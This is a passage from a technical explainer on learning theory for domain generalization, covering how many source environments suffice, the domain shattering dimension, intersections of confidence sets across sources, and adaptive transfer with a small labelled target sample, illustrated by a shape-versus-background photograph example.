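With 1,000 hypotheses, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 9.9, so the learner needs 100 environments. With probability at least 95%, every surviving hypothesis has an error of at most b in at least 90% of all environments.

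With only five environments, the guarantee is almost empty. The formula gives γ = 9.9/5, or about 2, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1. Using (1 − γ)^N without the exponential approximation lowers the bound to 0.86, which still allows a surviving hypothesis to fail in 86% of environments. More photographs from the same five sources would not change either figure, because the bound depends on the number of environments, not photographs.

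The background rule shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that one environment in ten resembles E and the rest resemble A. Then there is about a 59% chance (0.9^5) that five random sources include no environment like E, in which case the background rule survives. The learner in the running example was lucky to have E among its five sources. With 100 sources, the probability of drawing no environment like E is about 0.003%.

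The calculation assumes that each source's true errors are known. Estimating them from photographs adds a second failure probability. If this is also 0.05, the overall guarantee holds with probability at least 90%. The union bound must then cover 100 sources, so each source needs 2,112 photographs instead of 1,696.

This guarantee applies to each survivor separately. Suppose there are ten survivors and each fails in a different tenth of all environments. Each is reliable in 90% of environments, yet some survivor fails in every environment. The 90% figure still applies to a learner that must use a single survivor, but the comparison with the worst survivor gives no useful bound in any environment. Dwork and colleagues make the same distinction for their more general result.

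### The domain shattering dimension

The calculation fails for an infinite class because ln|H| is infinite. The VC dimension solved this problem for examples, and *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) introduces a counterpart for environments. Given two error levels a < b, H shatters a set of environments if, for every split of the set into two parts, some hypothesis in H has error below a in every environment of one part and above b in every environment of the other. The domain shattering dimension G is the size of the largest set that H shatters.

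To shatter A and E, for example, H must contain four kinds of hypothesis: one that does well in both, one that does badly in both, one that does well only in A, and one that does well only in E. If H contains all four, knowing that a hypothesis does well in A doesn't show whether it does well in E. A large G means there are many environments with this kind of independence, so the learner has to see many of them.

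Both levels are the same for all environments in the set. An older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, lets the threshold vary between environments, and Dwork, Hu and Shao show that it can greatly overestimate how many sources the learner needs. If every hypothesis has an error below b in every environment, the learner needs no sources, but the fat-shattering dimension can still be large because the hypotheses differ at some lower threshold.

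Their learner outputs the hypothesis whose largest measured error over the sources is lowest. Suppose that some h* has an error below a in every environment, with a little room for measurement error. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the output's error exceeds b on a share of environments of at most the order of

(G ln² N + ln(1/δ))/N.

The proof covers every hypothesis with a true error below a in all the sources, however the learner found it. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues extend it to the whole benchmark set. If a hypothesis has an error of at most b in every source, its error exceeds the slightly higher level b + η in only a similarly small share of environments. Here G has b + η as its upper level and a gap of η/2 between the levels. To bring the share down to γ, the learner needs roughly G/γ environments, up to logarithmic factors.

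The lower bound has nearly the same form. Dwork, Hu and Shao take G environments that H shatters and make a second version of each by reversing its labels and diluting it with easy examples. In their distribution over environments, most draws give an environment where every hypothesis is correct. The remaining draws, with a total probability of 4γ, are spread equally over G rare environments, with the version of each chosen in advance by a coin toss. No predictor can do well on both versions, so the learner can only guess for an environment it has not seen. To succeed, it has to see about half of the rare environments, which takes on the order of G/γ draws.

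The two bounds don't match exactly, because the lower bound uses a stricter error level than b and needs the reversed environments, which the original family may not contain. Some such addition is unavoidable, because if every environment has its own separate kind of input, the learner can combine the best predictor for each kind into one without seeing any source, however large G is.

Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that the new dimension G is at most of the order of d ln(1/α), where d is the VC dimension and α = b − a is the margin between the two levels, and that some classes reach this order. A class that is learnable from a single environment is therefore also learnable across environments, given enough of them. Shattering G environments also takes at least 2^G hypotheses, so G is at most 9 for the 1,000 classifiers.

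The frost rules show that G can exceed d. They have a VC dimension of 1, but as the threshold temperature t rises, a rule's error at one weather station can rise and fall many times. If it does so at different temperatures at different stations, the same family of rules can shatter several stations. Each extra station requires twice as many rules, and that many rises and falls fit only if each one is small. With b at 30%, the construction in the paper shatters four stations when the margin is 1 percentage point and seven when it is 0.1 points.

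G can also be far smaller than d, because similar environments are hard to shatter. Suppose every environment is close to one of c reference environments, meaning that if a hypothesis has an error of at most b in either the environment or its reference, its errors in the two differ by at most half the margin. Then G is at most c. If every source of photographs is close to A or E in this sense, G is at most 2, no matter how rich the class of classifiers is. But computing G, like computing the VC dimension, is generally hard, so a learner may not know how many environments are enough.

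### When only one hypothesis survives

The comparison with the worst survivor is most useful when h* is the only survivor, because the output then has the same target error as h*. This can happen only if the sources contain evidence against every other hypothesis.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, study the question for a learner that sees growing collections of correctly labelled inputs. The version space contains the hypotheses that fit all the labels so far. They prove that the version space shrinks to the true rule after finitely many stages exactly when the correct labels on some finite set of inputs rule out every other hypothesis. The order of the inputs affects how long this takes but not whether it happens.

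Frost rules with temperatures in whole degrees illustrate the condition. The rule "frost below 0" is the only one in the class that predicts frost at −1 and no frost at 0, so these two readings identify it. If the class also includes the rule "never frost", no finite set of readings identifies that rule, because a frost rule with a threshold colder than all of them fits equally well. A learner can still get the right answer by assuming "never frost" until it sees a frost. Yang and colleagues prove for a different class that a learner can likewise have the correct rule from the start without the data ever eliminating all the alternatives.

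With noisy labels, the learner compares measured errors instead of looking for contradictions. If the class is finite and samples grow without limit, threshold sets will leave only h* when every other hypothesis has a true error above q in at least one source. For near-optimal sets to do the same, every other hypothesis must have positive excess risk in at least one source. In the photograph example, q is 16% and texture misclassifies 15% of the photographs from every source, so threshold sets will not reliably eliminate it, however many photographs the learner has from A to E.

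A small class doesn't help either if the sources don't cover the right inputs. Yang and colleagues show that for any class of at least three hypotheses on infinitely many inputs, and for any number m, there is a training set of m inputs from which no learner can identify every possible true rule. The proof uses three of the hypotheses. With two possible labels, at least two of the three agree on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs, and all m training inputs can come from those. In the photograph example, the shape and background rules are both right, and therefore agree, on at least 88% of the photographs from A to D. The learner can't tell the two rules apart using photographs on which they agree, however many it collects.

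A learner can still fail even if it only has to reach a small error instead of finding the exact rule. If the hypothesis class is finite, examples are sampled at random, and every input has some chance of appearing, then enough examples will give a low error on any target distribution. But if some inputs never appear, there are cases in which every learner has at least a 50% chance of exceeding a fixed error on some true rule, even with unlimited examples.

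### What to output when several survive

Every survivor satisfies the guarantees above, so a learner can choose one on other grounds, such as simplicity or speed. It could also combine them by majority vote. For yes-or-no labels, the vote's error is at most twice the survivors' average error, because at least half of them are wrong wherever the vote is wrong. But the majority vote need not be a survivor, and its error can exceed the worst survivor's.

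Another option is to answer only where all the survivors agree and to abstain elsewhere. As long as h* is among the survivors, every answer is the one h* would have given, so

P_T(the learner answers and is wrong) ≤ R_T(h*).

Suppose that shape is h* and that shape and texture disagree on 55% of the photographs from F. The learner answers on the other 45%, and at most 10% of all photographs get a wrong answer. Up to 10/45, or 22%, of its answers could be wrong, because shape's errors may all fall on photographs where the survivors agree. The learner's caution also leaves more than half of the photographs to someone else.

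With more than two possible labels, the learner can output the set of all labels that the surviving hypotheses predict, such as "cow" and "camel". This set always contains h*'s prediction, so it misses the true label no more often than h* does. It is most useful when the survivors are few or similar. If they include a hypothesis for every possible labelling, the set contains every label and is uninformative.

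Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, train predictors to output sets of labels without first finding the surviving hypotheses. They want the sets to be small but still contain the true label often enough in as many new environments as possible. For each label, they compute the share of its examples for which the predicted set omits that label, and they measure failure by the highest of these shares. This matters in diagnosis, where a predictor could have a low average error and still miss most cases of a rare disease.

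The number of environments also limits this approach. Tsibulsky and colleagues define shattering with a single threshold, leaving no margin between success and failure. They prove that linear predictors with two or more input features can then shatter any number of environments, so uniform guarantees from a finite sample of environments are impossible. This fits the d ln(1/α) bound above, which grows without limit as the margin α shrinks to zero. Tsibulsky and colleagues recover a guarantee by requiring the inputs for each label to follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance may differ between environments only in scale.

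### Using unlabelled data from the target

Unlabelled examples from the target are often much cheaper than labelled ones, and they show how often the survivors disagree there. This limits how much the learner can lose by choosing the wrong survivor. If ĥ is the survivor it outputs and h* is also among the survivors, then

R_T(ĥ) ≤ R_T(h*) + P_T(ĥ ≠ h*) ≤ R_T(h*) + max P_T(ĥ ≠ h),

where the maximum runs over all survivors h. The first step holds because ĥ can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The learner doesn't know which survivor is h*, so the second step allows for the one that disagrees with ĥ most often. Estimating the maximum takes no labels.

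If the shape and texture rules disagree on only 4% of the photographs from a new source, choosing the wrong one raises the error rate by at most 4 percentage points. In F, they disagree on 55%, so the wrong choice could raise it by as much as 55 points. At least one rule is wrong wherever they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 55%, and the worse rule errs on at least 27.5% of the photographs. The learner can calculate these bounds without labels from F, but it can't tell which rule is worse.

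A sample gives only estimates of these disagreements, but Hoeffding's inequality applies as before. With 20 survivors, and therefore 190 pairs, 2,000 independent unlabelled photographs are enough to ensure with probability at least 95% that no pair's true disagreement exceeds its measured one by more than 4.5 percentage points. Because the source data have already determined the list of survivors, the same target photographs can be used to compare all of them. The learner can then output the most central survivor, the one whose largest disagreement with any other is smallest. If three survivors have pairwise disagreements of 4%, 4% and 8%, choosing the one that disagrees with each of the others by 4% reduces the possible loss from 8 points to 4.

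None of this bounds the error of h*. The surviving hypotheses may agree perfectly in the target because they all make the same mistakes there, and h* is assumed to be good enough only in the source environments. Unlabelled data can't reveal these shared mistakes. Dwork, Hu and Shao leave open whether a learner that adjusts its hypothesis to unlabelled target data could also use fewer source environments than G and still perform well in every unseen one.

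## Computing the intersection, and handling one that is empty or too large

Every hypothesis in the intersection has the guarantee relative to the benchmark set, so the learner has to find only one. How hard that is depends on the hypothesis class. Dwork and colleagues don't address computation, as proofs about sample size usually don't, and let their learner output any hypothesis that passes every test. If none passes, it outputs an arbitrary fixed one. This doesn't affect the proof, because the intersection is empty with probability at most δ. In practice, whoever runs the learner needs to find out why the intersection is empty.

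### Computing the sets

For a small finite class, a computer can find the intersection by counting each classifier's errors in every source. With 1,000 classifiers, five sources and 2,000 photographs from each, it makes 10 million predictions and applies the membership rule to the error counts. Threshold sets require fewer predictions, because only the classifiers that pass in source A need to be tested in source B. With near-optimal sets, the learner must still find the lowest measured error over the whole class in every source. If it compared the remaining classifiers only with each other, the best of them would always pass. The intersection could then never be empty, and the learner would miss a conflict between sources.

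For an infinite class, the distinct labellings of a sample are usually far too many to list. With a VC dimension of 9 and 10,000 photographs, the upper bound is about 10^31 labellings. The learner then needs a class whose structure makes the confidence sets easy to describe.

Linear regression with squared loss is such a class. A hypothesis is a vector w of coefficients, and ŵ is the vector with the lowest average squared error on one environment's sample. Because the squared error is quadratic and has its minimum at ŵ, the excess of any other vector is exactly

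R̂(w) − R̂(ŵ) = (w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ̂ (w − ŵ),

where Σ̂ is the matrix of average products of the inputs. The near-optimal set is therefore an ellipsoid centred on ŵ. Hanneke and Kpotufe set the limit at 6ε, where ε is proportional to σ²(d + ln(1/τ))/n if the true relationship is linear. Here d is the number of coefficients and σ measures the noise. With probability at least 1 − 2τ, the ellipsoid contains every w whose excess risk is at most ε and none whose excess risk is above 26ε. The result requires bounded inputs, noise without heavy tails, a known upper bound on σ, and a sample large enough for Σ̂ to be close to its true value.

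The ellipsoid is long in directions where the inputs vary little, because the data constrain the coefficients only weakly there. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have mean squares of 1 and 0.01 in one environment and the reverse in another. With a limit of 0.04, the first ellipse extends 0.2 from its centre along the first coefficient and 2 along the second. These lengths are swapped in the second ellipse. If the ellipses share a centre, their intersection extends at most 0.2 from it along either coefficient, so the two environments together narrow down both coefficients, while each alone narrows down only one.

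A surviving hypothesis is a w that satisfies one quadratic inequality per environment. The inequalities are convex, and Hanneke and Kpotufe note that standard convex programming can solve the problem efficiently. They treat one source and one target, but further environments only add constraints. A convenient formulation adds the same slack to every limit and minimises that slack. If the minimum is zero or negative, the sets intersect. If it is positive, the solver also returns weights on the environments that prove the intersection is empty. By Helly's theorem, if a collection of ellipsoids in d dimensions has no common point, then some group of at most d + 1 of them has no common point either. With ten coefficients and a hundred sources, for example, at most eleven sources are needed to demonstrate the conflict.

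Classification error isn't convex, and even finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on one sample is computationally hard in the worst case. Replacing the error with a smooth convex loss makes the search easy, but a classifier with few errors can have a high convex loss, so the resulting sets may exclude h*.

Exhaustive search is sometimes possible for small decision trees. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick, 2025) uses TreeFarms, an algorithm by Xin and colleagues that lists every sparse tree whose objective is within a chosen margin of the best. A learner could run it once per environment and intersect the lists. Such objectives usually add a penalty λ for each leaf, whereas the confidence set depends only on errors. If trees have at most L leaves, widening the margin by λ(L − 1) ensures that the list includes every tree in the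 confidence set, and the learner can then remove the extra trees by checking their error counts.

Many trees on such a list make identical predictions because they apply the same tests in a different order. Nguyen and colleagues group the trees by their classification patterns and keep one from each group. With several environments, the learner should do this only after intersecting. Two trees that agree on every photograph from A may disagree in E, and keeping only one could discard the better tree for E.

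There is no comparable list for neural networks. The learner can instead train a network to bring its measured error below q in every source, for example by penalising any excess over q. If training succeeds, the learner has one candidate. If it fails, the intersection may still contain a network that training didn't find.

Fresh data can at least certify the candidate. With 2,000 photographs from each of the five sources, none of them used in training, Hoeffding's inequality requires an allowance of only 3.4 percentage points, because there is only one network to test. If the network errs on at most 18.6% of the photographs from every source, then with at least 95% confidence its true error is at most 22% in all five, and it belongs to the benchmark set. For a rich class of networks, membership is weak evidence about its error on the target, because the set probably also contains networks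 that match the candidate on the sources and fail badly elsewhere.

A learner that can't list a set may still be able to estimate its size. Semenova and colleagues derive a formula for the volume of the near-optimal set in linear regression. For other classes, they draw hypotheses at random and record what share qualifies. Sampling works poorly when that share is tiny. If one hypothesis in a million qualifies, the learner needs about 3 million draws for a 95% chance of seeing one. The share tends to be smaller in richer classes. Semenova and colleagues increased the depth of decision trees or the degree of polynomials on 52 data sets, and beyond a certain point the qualifying share shrank while the lowest measured error barely changed.

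### When nothing survives

An empty intersection is evidence against the assumption that a shared hypothesis exists. If h* exists and the membership rule suits it, the intersection can be empty only when at least one set excludes h*, which happens with probability at most δ. Rejecting the assumption whenever the intersection is empty is therefore a statistical test at level δ. A nonempty intersection does not show that a shared hypothesis exists, because with small samples the sets are wide and may well overlap even without one.

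Chance is often a much less likely explanation for an empty intersection than δ suggests. With threshold sets, a cut-off of 16% and 2,000 photographs per source, the probability that any of the five sources drops shape is below 3 in a million, by Hoeffding's inequality. To check further for chance, the learner can repeat the procedure on fresh samples. If h* exists, two independent runs both give an empty intersection with probability at most δ², or 0.25%.

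Each hypothesis in H has a highest measured error across the sources. Let v be the lowest of these. For threshold sets, how badly the assumption fails can be measured by v, and the sets intersect exactly when v is at most q. If all measured errors are within r of the true ones, every hypothesis in H has a true error of at least v − r in some source. With v = 20% and r = 5.5 points, no hypothesis has a true error below 14.5% in every source, so a ceiling of a = 10% was too optimistic.

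The learner can continue by raising the limit to v, even after seeing the data, because the radius covers all hypotheses at once. Every hypothesis that then remains has a true error of at most v + r, here 25.5%, in every source. However, raising the limit also enlarges the benchmark set, and the worst member of the larger set may do worse in the target than the worst member of the original.

Raising the limit makes sense only if the class contains no better hypothesis. If one source's threshold set is empty, either the class is too small for that source or the source's labels are too noisy. If every source has good hypotheses but none is good for all sources, a richer class might contain one that is, such as a classifier that uses the scenery only where it is informative. Enlarging the class from 1,000 to a million candidates raises the number of photographs needed per source from 1,696 to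 2,655. The learner should either plan the larger class in advance and divide δ between the two attempts, or use fresh data for the second.

Sometimes no class is rich enough. Suppose that A and E contain the same photographs in the same proportions, but the annotators in E label 30% of them differently. Any classifier gets each of those photographs wrong in at least one of the two sources, so its two error rates add up to at least 30%. At least one of the rates must then be 15% or more, so no classifier can have an error of 10% in both sources. This kind of conflict can't arise if the sources have no inputs in common, and in that case a richer class might still help.

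### When more data remove the answer

An intersection can also be empty because the membership rule uses the wrong criterion. This happens with near-optimal sets in the photograph example. Background beats shape by 8 points in A to D, and the sets exclude shape there once their margin eventually shrinks below that gap. The table shows the results for a failure probability of 0.01 per source.

| Photographs per source | Margin 2r | Shape in each of A to D | Background in E |
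|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 11.0 points | almost always kept | almost always dropped |
| 3,800 | 8.0 points | kept about half the time | dropped |
| 8,000 | 5.5 points | almost always dropped | dropped |
| 15,300 | 4.0 points | dropped whenever the bounds hold | dropped |

The last row follows from the radius r. When all measured errors are within r of the true ones, shape's measured error in A exceeds background's by at least 0.08 − 2r. This is more than the margin of 2r when r is below 0.02, which requires about 15,300 photographs with 1,000 hypotheses. Any hypothesis in the intersection must then have an excess risk below 8 points in each source. Unless one of the other 998 candidates does, the intersection is empty.

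The empty intersection shows that no single candidate is optimal in all five sources. A durable rule may still exist, because the threshold sets built from the same 15,300 photographs include the shape rule in every source.

Comparing the two rules on the same data is a useful check, and so is repeating the analysis on smaller random subsamples. If the near-optimal sets intersect at 2,000 examples but not at 15,000, while the threshold sets still intersect, the shared hypothesis is probably good enough but not optimal.

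| Cause of an empty intersection | How to recognise it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Survivors appear with fresh samples | Use the fresh samples |
| Class too small | A richer class has survivors | Enlarge the class |
| No shared hypothesis | Inputs overlap but their labels conflict | Raise the limit or allow exceptions |
| Wrong membership rule | Near-optimal sets separate as samples grow, while threshold sets still meet | Use threshold sets or a wider margin |

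An intersection that is nonempty but excludes the right hypothesis is worse than an empty one, because the learner gets no warning. Suppose the learner has only sources A to D, again with 15,300 photographs each. All four near-optimal sets contain background and exclude shape, so the learner outputs background or something close to it. Nothing in the data suggests a problem until the learner meets an environment like E, where background misclassifies 30% of the photographs.

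Threshold sets from A to D would have kept both rules. The learner still couldn't tell which to use, but it could see from unlabelled photographs from the new environment that the two disagree. In E they disagree on at least 20% of photographs, because their error rates differ by that much. A learner that isn't sure h* is optimal can therefore compute threshold sets alongside near-optimal ones and examine any hypothesis that only the threshold sets keep.

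### When too many survive

A large intersection often means the sources were too similar. Four sources like A remove no more hypotheses than one does, apart from a few near the cut-off. Small samples, noisy labels and a loose limit can also leave the intersection large. Nguyen and colleagues cite work showing that, at a fixed sample size, more label noise increases the number of models that perform almost equally well.

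The sizes of the individual sets help distinguish these explanations. If each source keeps most of the class, the learner needs more or cleaner data, or a stricter limit. If each source removes many hypotheses but the sources all remove nearly the same ones, they are redundant, and more photographs from the same places will shrink the intersection very little.

Unlabelled data can show which new source would help. When two survivors disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on more than a fraction 2b of a source's inputs, at least one has an error above b on that source. With b at 22%, they must disagree on more than 44% of the inputs. Shape and texture disagree on 55% of the blurred photographs from F, so enough labels from F would eliminate at least one of them.

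Nguyen and colleagues use a related idea to choose single examples for labelling. They treat distinct near-optimal trees as a committee and request the label of the example on which the committee's votes are most divided. They report accuracy improvements of up to 20% on five benchmark data sets. Their experiments concern ordinary learning, so they don't show how well disagreement would work for choosing whole environments.

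### Allowing a few failures

A single anomalous source, such as a hospital that recorded its diagnoses wrongly, can empty the intersection. Dwork and colleagues therefore also study a relaxed benchmark set, which contains every hypothesis whose error exceeds b in at most a share γ of the N sources. It includes the strict benchmark set, whose hypotheses have error at most b in every source. The guarantee is weaker, because the learner only has to do no worse in the target than the worst member of this larger set.

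In return, the learning becomes much cheaper. Let k = ⌊γN⌋ + 1 be the smallest number of failures that disqualifies a hypothesis. The number of labelled examples needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

b/(b − a)² · ⌊N/k⌋ · (d + ln(1/δ)),

so ⌊N/k⌋ takes the place of N. With 100 sources and γ = 0.1, k is 11 and the factor falls from 100 to 9. With 10,000 sources it is still 9. The learner doesn't have to visit them all, because any hypothesis it must reject fails in more than a tenth of them and a random selection will include some of those. The omitted constants and logarithms may make the actual saving smaller.

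The proof that this can't be improved much takes a difficult strict problem with nine sources and copies each source at least 11 times to make 100. A hypothesis that fails in one original source then fails in at least 11 of the 100, which is more than γ allows. The relaxed problem with 100 sources is therefore exactly as hard as the strict problem with nine.

Dwork and colleagues give two learners that achieve this bound. The subset-certificate learner repeatedly picks a source at random and draws one example from it. Then, for every group of k sources, it pools the group's examples and rejects any hypothesis whose measured error on them is above the midpoint q. A hypothesis outside the relaxed benchmark set has error above b in at least k sources, so its average error over a group of k such sources is also above b, and it fails the test on that group. The universal hypothesis h* has average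 error at most a in every group, so it passes.

For N = 100 and k = 11, there are about 140 trillion groups, which is too many to test one by one, although the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of that number, about 33. If every source supplies the same number of examples, a hypothesis has its highest group average in the group of its k worst sources, so sorting its measured errors is enough.

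The test is stricter than the definition of the benchmark set. A rule with 30% error in five sources and 2% in the other 95 averages 14.7% error over its worst 11 sources and passes a cut-off of 16%. If its error is 30% in ten sources instead, it still belongs to the relaxed benchmark set, but its average rises to 27.5% and it fails. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which only requires the learner to output one member of the set.

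In each round, the random-domain batch learner picks a source at random, draws a small batch of examples from it, and gives one penalty point to every hypothesis whose error rate on the batch exceeds q. After all the rounds, it outputs a hypothesis with the fewest points. Dwork and colleagues choose the batch size so that h* gets a point with probability at most k/(32N) per round, while a hypothesis outside the relaxed benchmark set gets one with probability at least 7k/(8N). For 100 sources and γ = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.3% and 9.6%, so after enough rounds h* will have fewer points than the hypotheses outside the set.

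Which learner needs less data depends mainly on k. The subset certificates must cover all groups at once, which adds a term of about k ln(eN/k) to d + ln(1/δ). This term is about 35 for 100 sources and about 3,300 for 10,000. The batch learner avoids it by using somewhat larger batches, so it suits very many sources better.

Both results still assume that h* has an error of at most a in every source, including the anomalous ones. As stated, they make learning more efficient but don't help when that assumption fails. However, the proof for the batch learner allows some exceptions. If h* has an error above a in at most k/4 sources, its probability of getting a point in each round is at most k/(4N) + k/(32N), or about 0.28k/N, which is well below 7k/(8N). The same argument then works with a larger constant. With 100 sources and γ = 0.1, h* could exceed a in two of them.

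If the environments are random draws from one distribution, members of the relaxed benchmark set also do well in most new environments. Dwork and colleagues show that the share of new environments in which a member's error exceeds b + η is at most γ plus a term that shrinks as N grows. With γ = 0.1, this bound never falls below 10%, however many source environments there are. For constant γ, the total number of labels needed no longer depends on N, although the number of environments must still grow with the domain shattering dimension.

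The greatest danger is that the exceptional source may be the informative one. With five sources and γ = 0.2, a hypothesis may fail in one source. The background hypothesis fails only in E, so the relaxed benchmark set includes it again. Nothing in the source data shows whether E is an anomaly or resembles the target, so the learner has to know something about how E came about.

### Relaxed intersections and majority votes

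A simpler repair works directly on the confidence sets. In set-membership estimation, a relaxed intersection contains every parameter value that belongs to all but at most j of the sets. If at most j of the measurements break their assumed error bounds, it still contains the true value. The same operation on confidence sets of hypotheses has a probabilistic guarantee. Let each of N sets miss h* with probability at most α. The expected number of sets that miss it is then at most Nα, so by Markov's inequality

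P(more than j sets miss h*) ≤ Nα/(j + 1).

Setting j to zero gives the union bound for the ordinary intersection.

A majority vote keeps every hypothesis that belongs to more than half of the sets. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) gives its error bound as αN/⌈N/2⌉, which follows from the same inequality. For an even number of sets this is 2α, so merging sets that each have 95% coverage gives a set with at least 90% coverage. The worst case occurs when either all the sets contain the true value or just enough of them miss it to exclude it from the merged set. If all the sets are identical, the merged set has the same coverage as each of them.

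Samples from different environments are usually independent, so many sets are very unlikely to miss h* at once. The table compares the rules for five sets that each miss h* with probability 0.01.

| Rule | Error bound for any dependence | Error if the samples are independent | Threshold sets keep background |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all five sets | 5% | 4.9% | no |
| In at least four | 2.5% | 0.1% | yes |
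| In at least three | 1.7% | 0.001% | yes |

The relaxed rules are more likely to keep h* because they discard fewer hypotheses. These probabilities account only for sampling error, and they assume that every source's set is meant to contain the same h*. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* also makes this assumption, since its sets all estimate the same quantity. When a shortcut works in most sources but not all, voting favours hypotheses that rely on it.

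With near-optimal sets and 15,300 photographs per source, the ordinary intersection includes neither the shape rule nor the background rule. Allowing one exception, or taking a majority vote, restores the background rule, which A to D all keep, but still excludes the shape rule. The result is no longer empty, so the learner gets no warning that the background rule errs on 30% of the photographs in E.

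## Adding a small labelled sample from the target environment

A learner needs labels from the target to tell a rule that holds there from a shortcut that does equally well in every source, but a few labels can be enough. Suppose a wildlife station has 10,000 labelled photographs from elsewhere and pays an expert to label 100 from its own cameras. The 100 are too few to train a good classifier, but they may be enough to show that a rule based on scenery fails at this station. The station can then use the 10,000 to help choose among the remaining rules.

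Hanneke and Kpotufe analyse this combination in *Help Me Help You* for one source and one target. They measure each hypothesis by its excess risk and don't assume that the two environments share an optimal hypothesis.

### The weak modulus of transfer

Let H_S(ε) and H_T(ε) be the ε-minimal sets of the source and the target (the hypotheses with excess risk at most ε). Let ε_S and ε_T be the excess risks that a learner can guarantee in each environment from that environment's sample alone. The weak modulus of transfer is

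ω(ε) = the largest target excess risk of any h in H_S(ε).

The function ω(ε) is the largest target excess risk that a hypothesis can have when its source excess risk is at most ε. A learner with only source data can find a hypothesis with source excess risk at most ε_S, so it can guarantee a target excess risk of at most ω(ε_S).

Many older measures of the distance between environments give upper bounds on ω. For example, if no hypothesis's risk differs by more than D between the two environments, then ω(ε) ≤ ε + 2D. Such bounds can be loose because D covers all hypotheses, including those no sensible learner would output. D is also the same in both directions, whereas ω can be small from a hospital to a clinic and large in the other direction.

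A learner with labels from both environments can aim for min{ε_T, ω(ε_S)}, the guarantee from the more useful data set. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that a learner can't do much better in the worst case if all that is known about how the environments relate is an upper limit on ω that meets some mild conditions. Theories based on the weak modulus or on the older distances therefore can't show that combining the data sets is any better than choosing the more useful one.

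### The strong modulus of transfer

The strong modulus first restricts the class to the hypotheses that the target data allow:

ω(ε₁, ε₂) = the largest target excess risk of any h in H_T(ε₁) whose source risk is within ε₂ of the lowest source risk in H_T(ε₁).

Suppose the class contains two families of rules. Background-type rules have a source excess risk of 0 and a target excess risk of 0.25. Shape-type rules have excess risks ranging from 0 upwards, but each has the same excess risk in both environments. Let ε_T be 0.10 and ε_S be 0.01, which correspond to 100 target examples and 10,000 source examples at the rate n^(−1/2), ignoring constants.

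| Data | Rules that remain possible | Largest target excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | Background-type, and shape-type up to 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Target only | Shape-type up to 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both | Shape-type up to 0.01 | 0.01 |

The better data set alone guarantees 0.10, and the intersection guarantees 0.01. The target sample removes the background-type rules, which the source sample cannot remove, and the source sample separates good shape-type rules from mediocre ones. To guarantee 0.01 from the target sample alone, the station would need about 10,000 labelled photographs of its own instead of 100.

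The strong modulus is never larger than min{ε₁, ω(ε₂)}. Its definition compares source risks only within H_T(ε₁), which matters when the source's best hypotheses are all bad in the target. Comparing with the best hypothesis in the whole class could then rule out every hypothesis in H_T(ε₁). The restricted comparison always leaves at least one, because some hypothesis in H_T(ε₁) has the lowest source risk in that set or comes close to it.

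### Strong confidence sets

The learner knows neither modulus and can't compute H_S(ε) or H_T(ε), so it works with confidence sets. Hanneke and Kpotufe call a data-dependent set Ĥ an (ε, δ, C)-strong confidence set for an environment, with C > 1, if with probability at least 1 − δ

H(ε/C) ⊂ Ĥ ⊂ H(ε).

The set must contain every hypothesis with excess risk at most ε/C and none with excess risk above ε. It may include or exclude hypotheses in between. This is stricter than requiring the set to contain the best hypothesis, h*, because the set must also contain hypotheses that are slightly worse.

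Widening the margin of a near-optimal set makes it a strong confidence set. If the margin is 6r instead of 2r, the same argument as before shows that the set contains every hypothesis with excess risk at most 4r and none with excess risk above 8r, so ε = 8r and C = 2. For linear regression, the ellipsoid from the previous section is a strong confidence set with C = 26.

Because these constants are large, getting 8r down to 0.10 with 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05 takes about 34,000 examples. The figures of 100 and 10,000 above show how the requirements scale, not how many photographs this construction needs.

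### The adaptive procedure

The learner builds one confidence set from the source data and two from the target data, one inside the other.

1. The outer target set is a strong confidence set with accuracy ε_T and constant C₁.
2. The inner target set is a strong confidence set with accuracy ε_T/C₁ and constant C₂.
3. The source set is a strong confidence set with accuracy ε_S. Its constant doesn't affect the guarantee.
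4. If the outer target set and the source set have a member in common, the learner outputs any such member.
5. Otherwise, it outputs the hypothesis in the inner target set with the lowest measured error on the source data.

The procedure is adaptive because none of these steps uses ω or any other information about how the environments relate. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the output's target excess risk is at most

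- ω(ε_T, ε_S), if the sets in step 4 intersect or if a common good hypothesis exists;
- C₂ · ω(ε_T/C₁, ε̃_S) otherwise.

Here ε̃_S is the accuracy with which we can find the best source hypothesis within the inner target set from the source data. The common good hypothesis the theorem needs exists if ε_T exceeds the lowest target excess risk among hypotheses that are optimal in the source, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call the lower pivot. The 4 in 4δ covers failures of the three sets and of the search in step 5.

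The first bound follows immediately when the sets intersect, since any common member has target excess risk at most ε_T and source excess risk at most ε_S. The sets may not intersect even when a common good hypothesis g exists. In that case, the source set contains g, so the outer target set must exclude it, and g has target excess risk above ε_T/C₁. The output comes from the inner target set, where every hypothesis has target excess risk at most ε_T/C₁. It therefore has lower target excess risk than g, and the strong modulus already accounts for g's target excess risk. This argument is why there are two nested target sets.

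### When the environments have no good hypothesis in common

The photograph example shows what step 5 does. Let A be the source and E the target, and suppose every other candidate is a variant of shape whose error exceeds shape's by the same amount in both environments. Background has an excess risk of 0 in A and 0.20 in E, so the lower pivot is 0.20. Shape has an excess risk of 0.08 in A and 0 in E. With ε_T = 0.10 and ε_S = 0.01, the source set contains background but not shape, and the target sets contain shape but not background.

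The source data are still useful even though the intersection is empty, because they rank the variants of shape in the same order as the target does, and far more precisely than the small target sample can. If C₁ and C₂ are both 2 and ε̃_S is 0.01, the guarantee is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, compared with a weaker 0.10 from the target sample alone.

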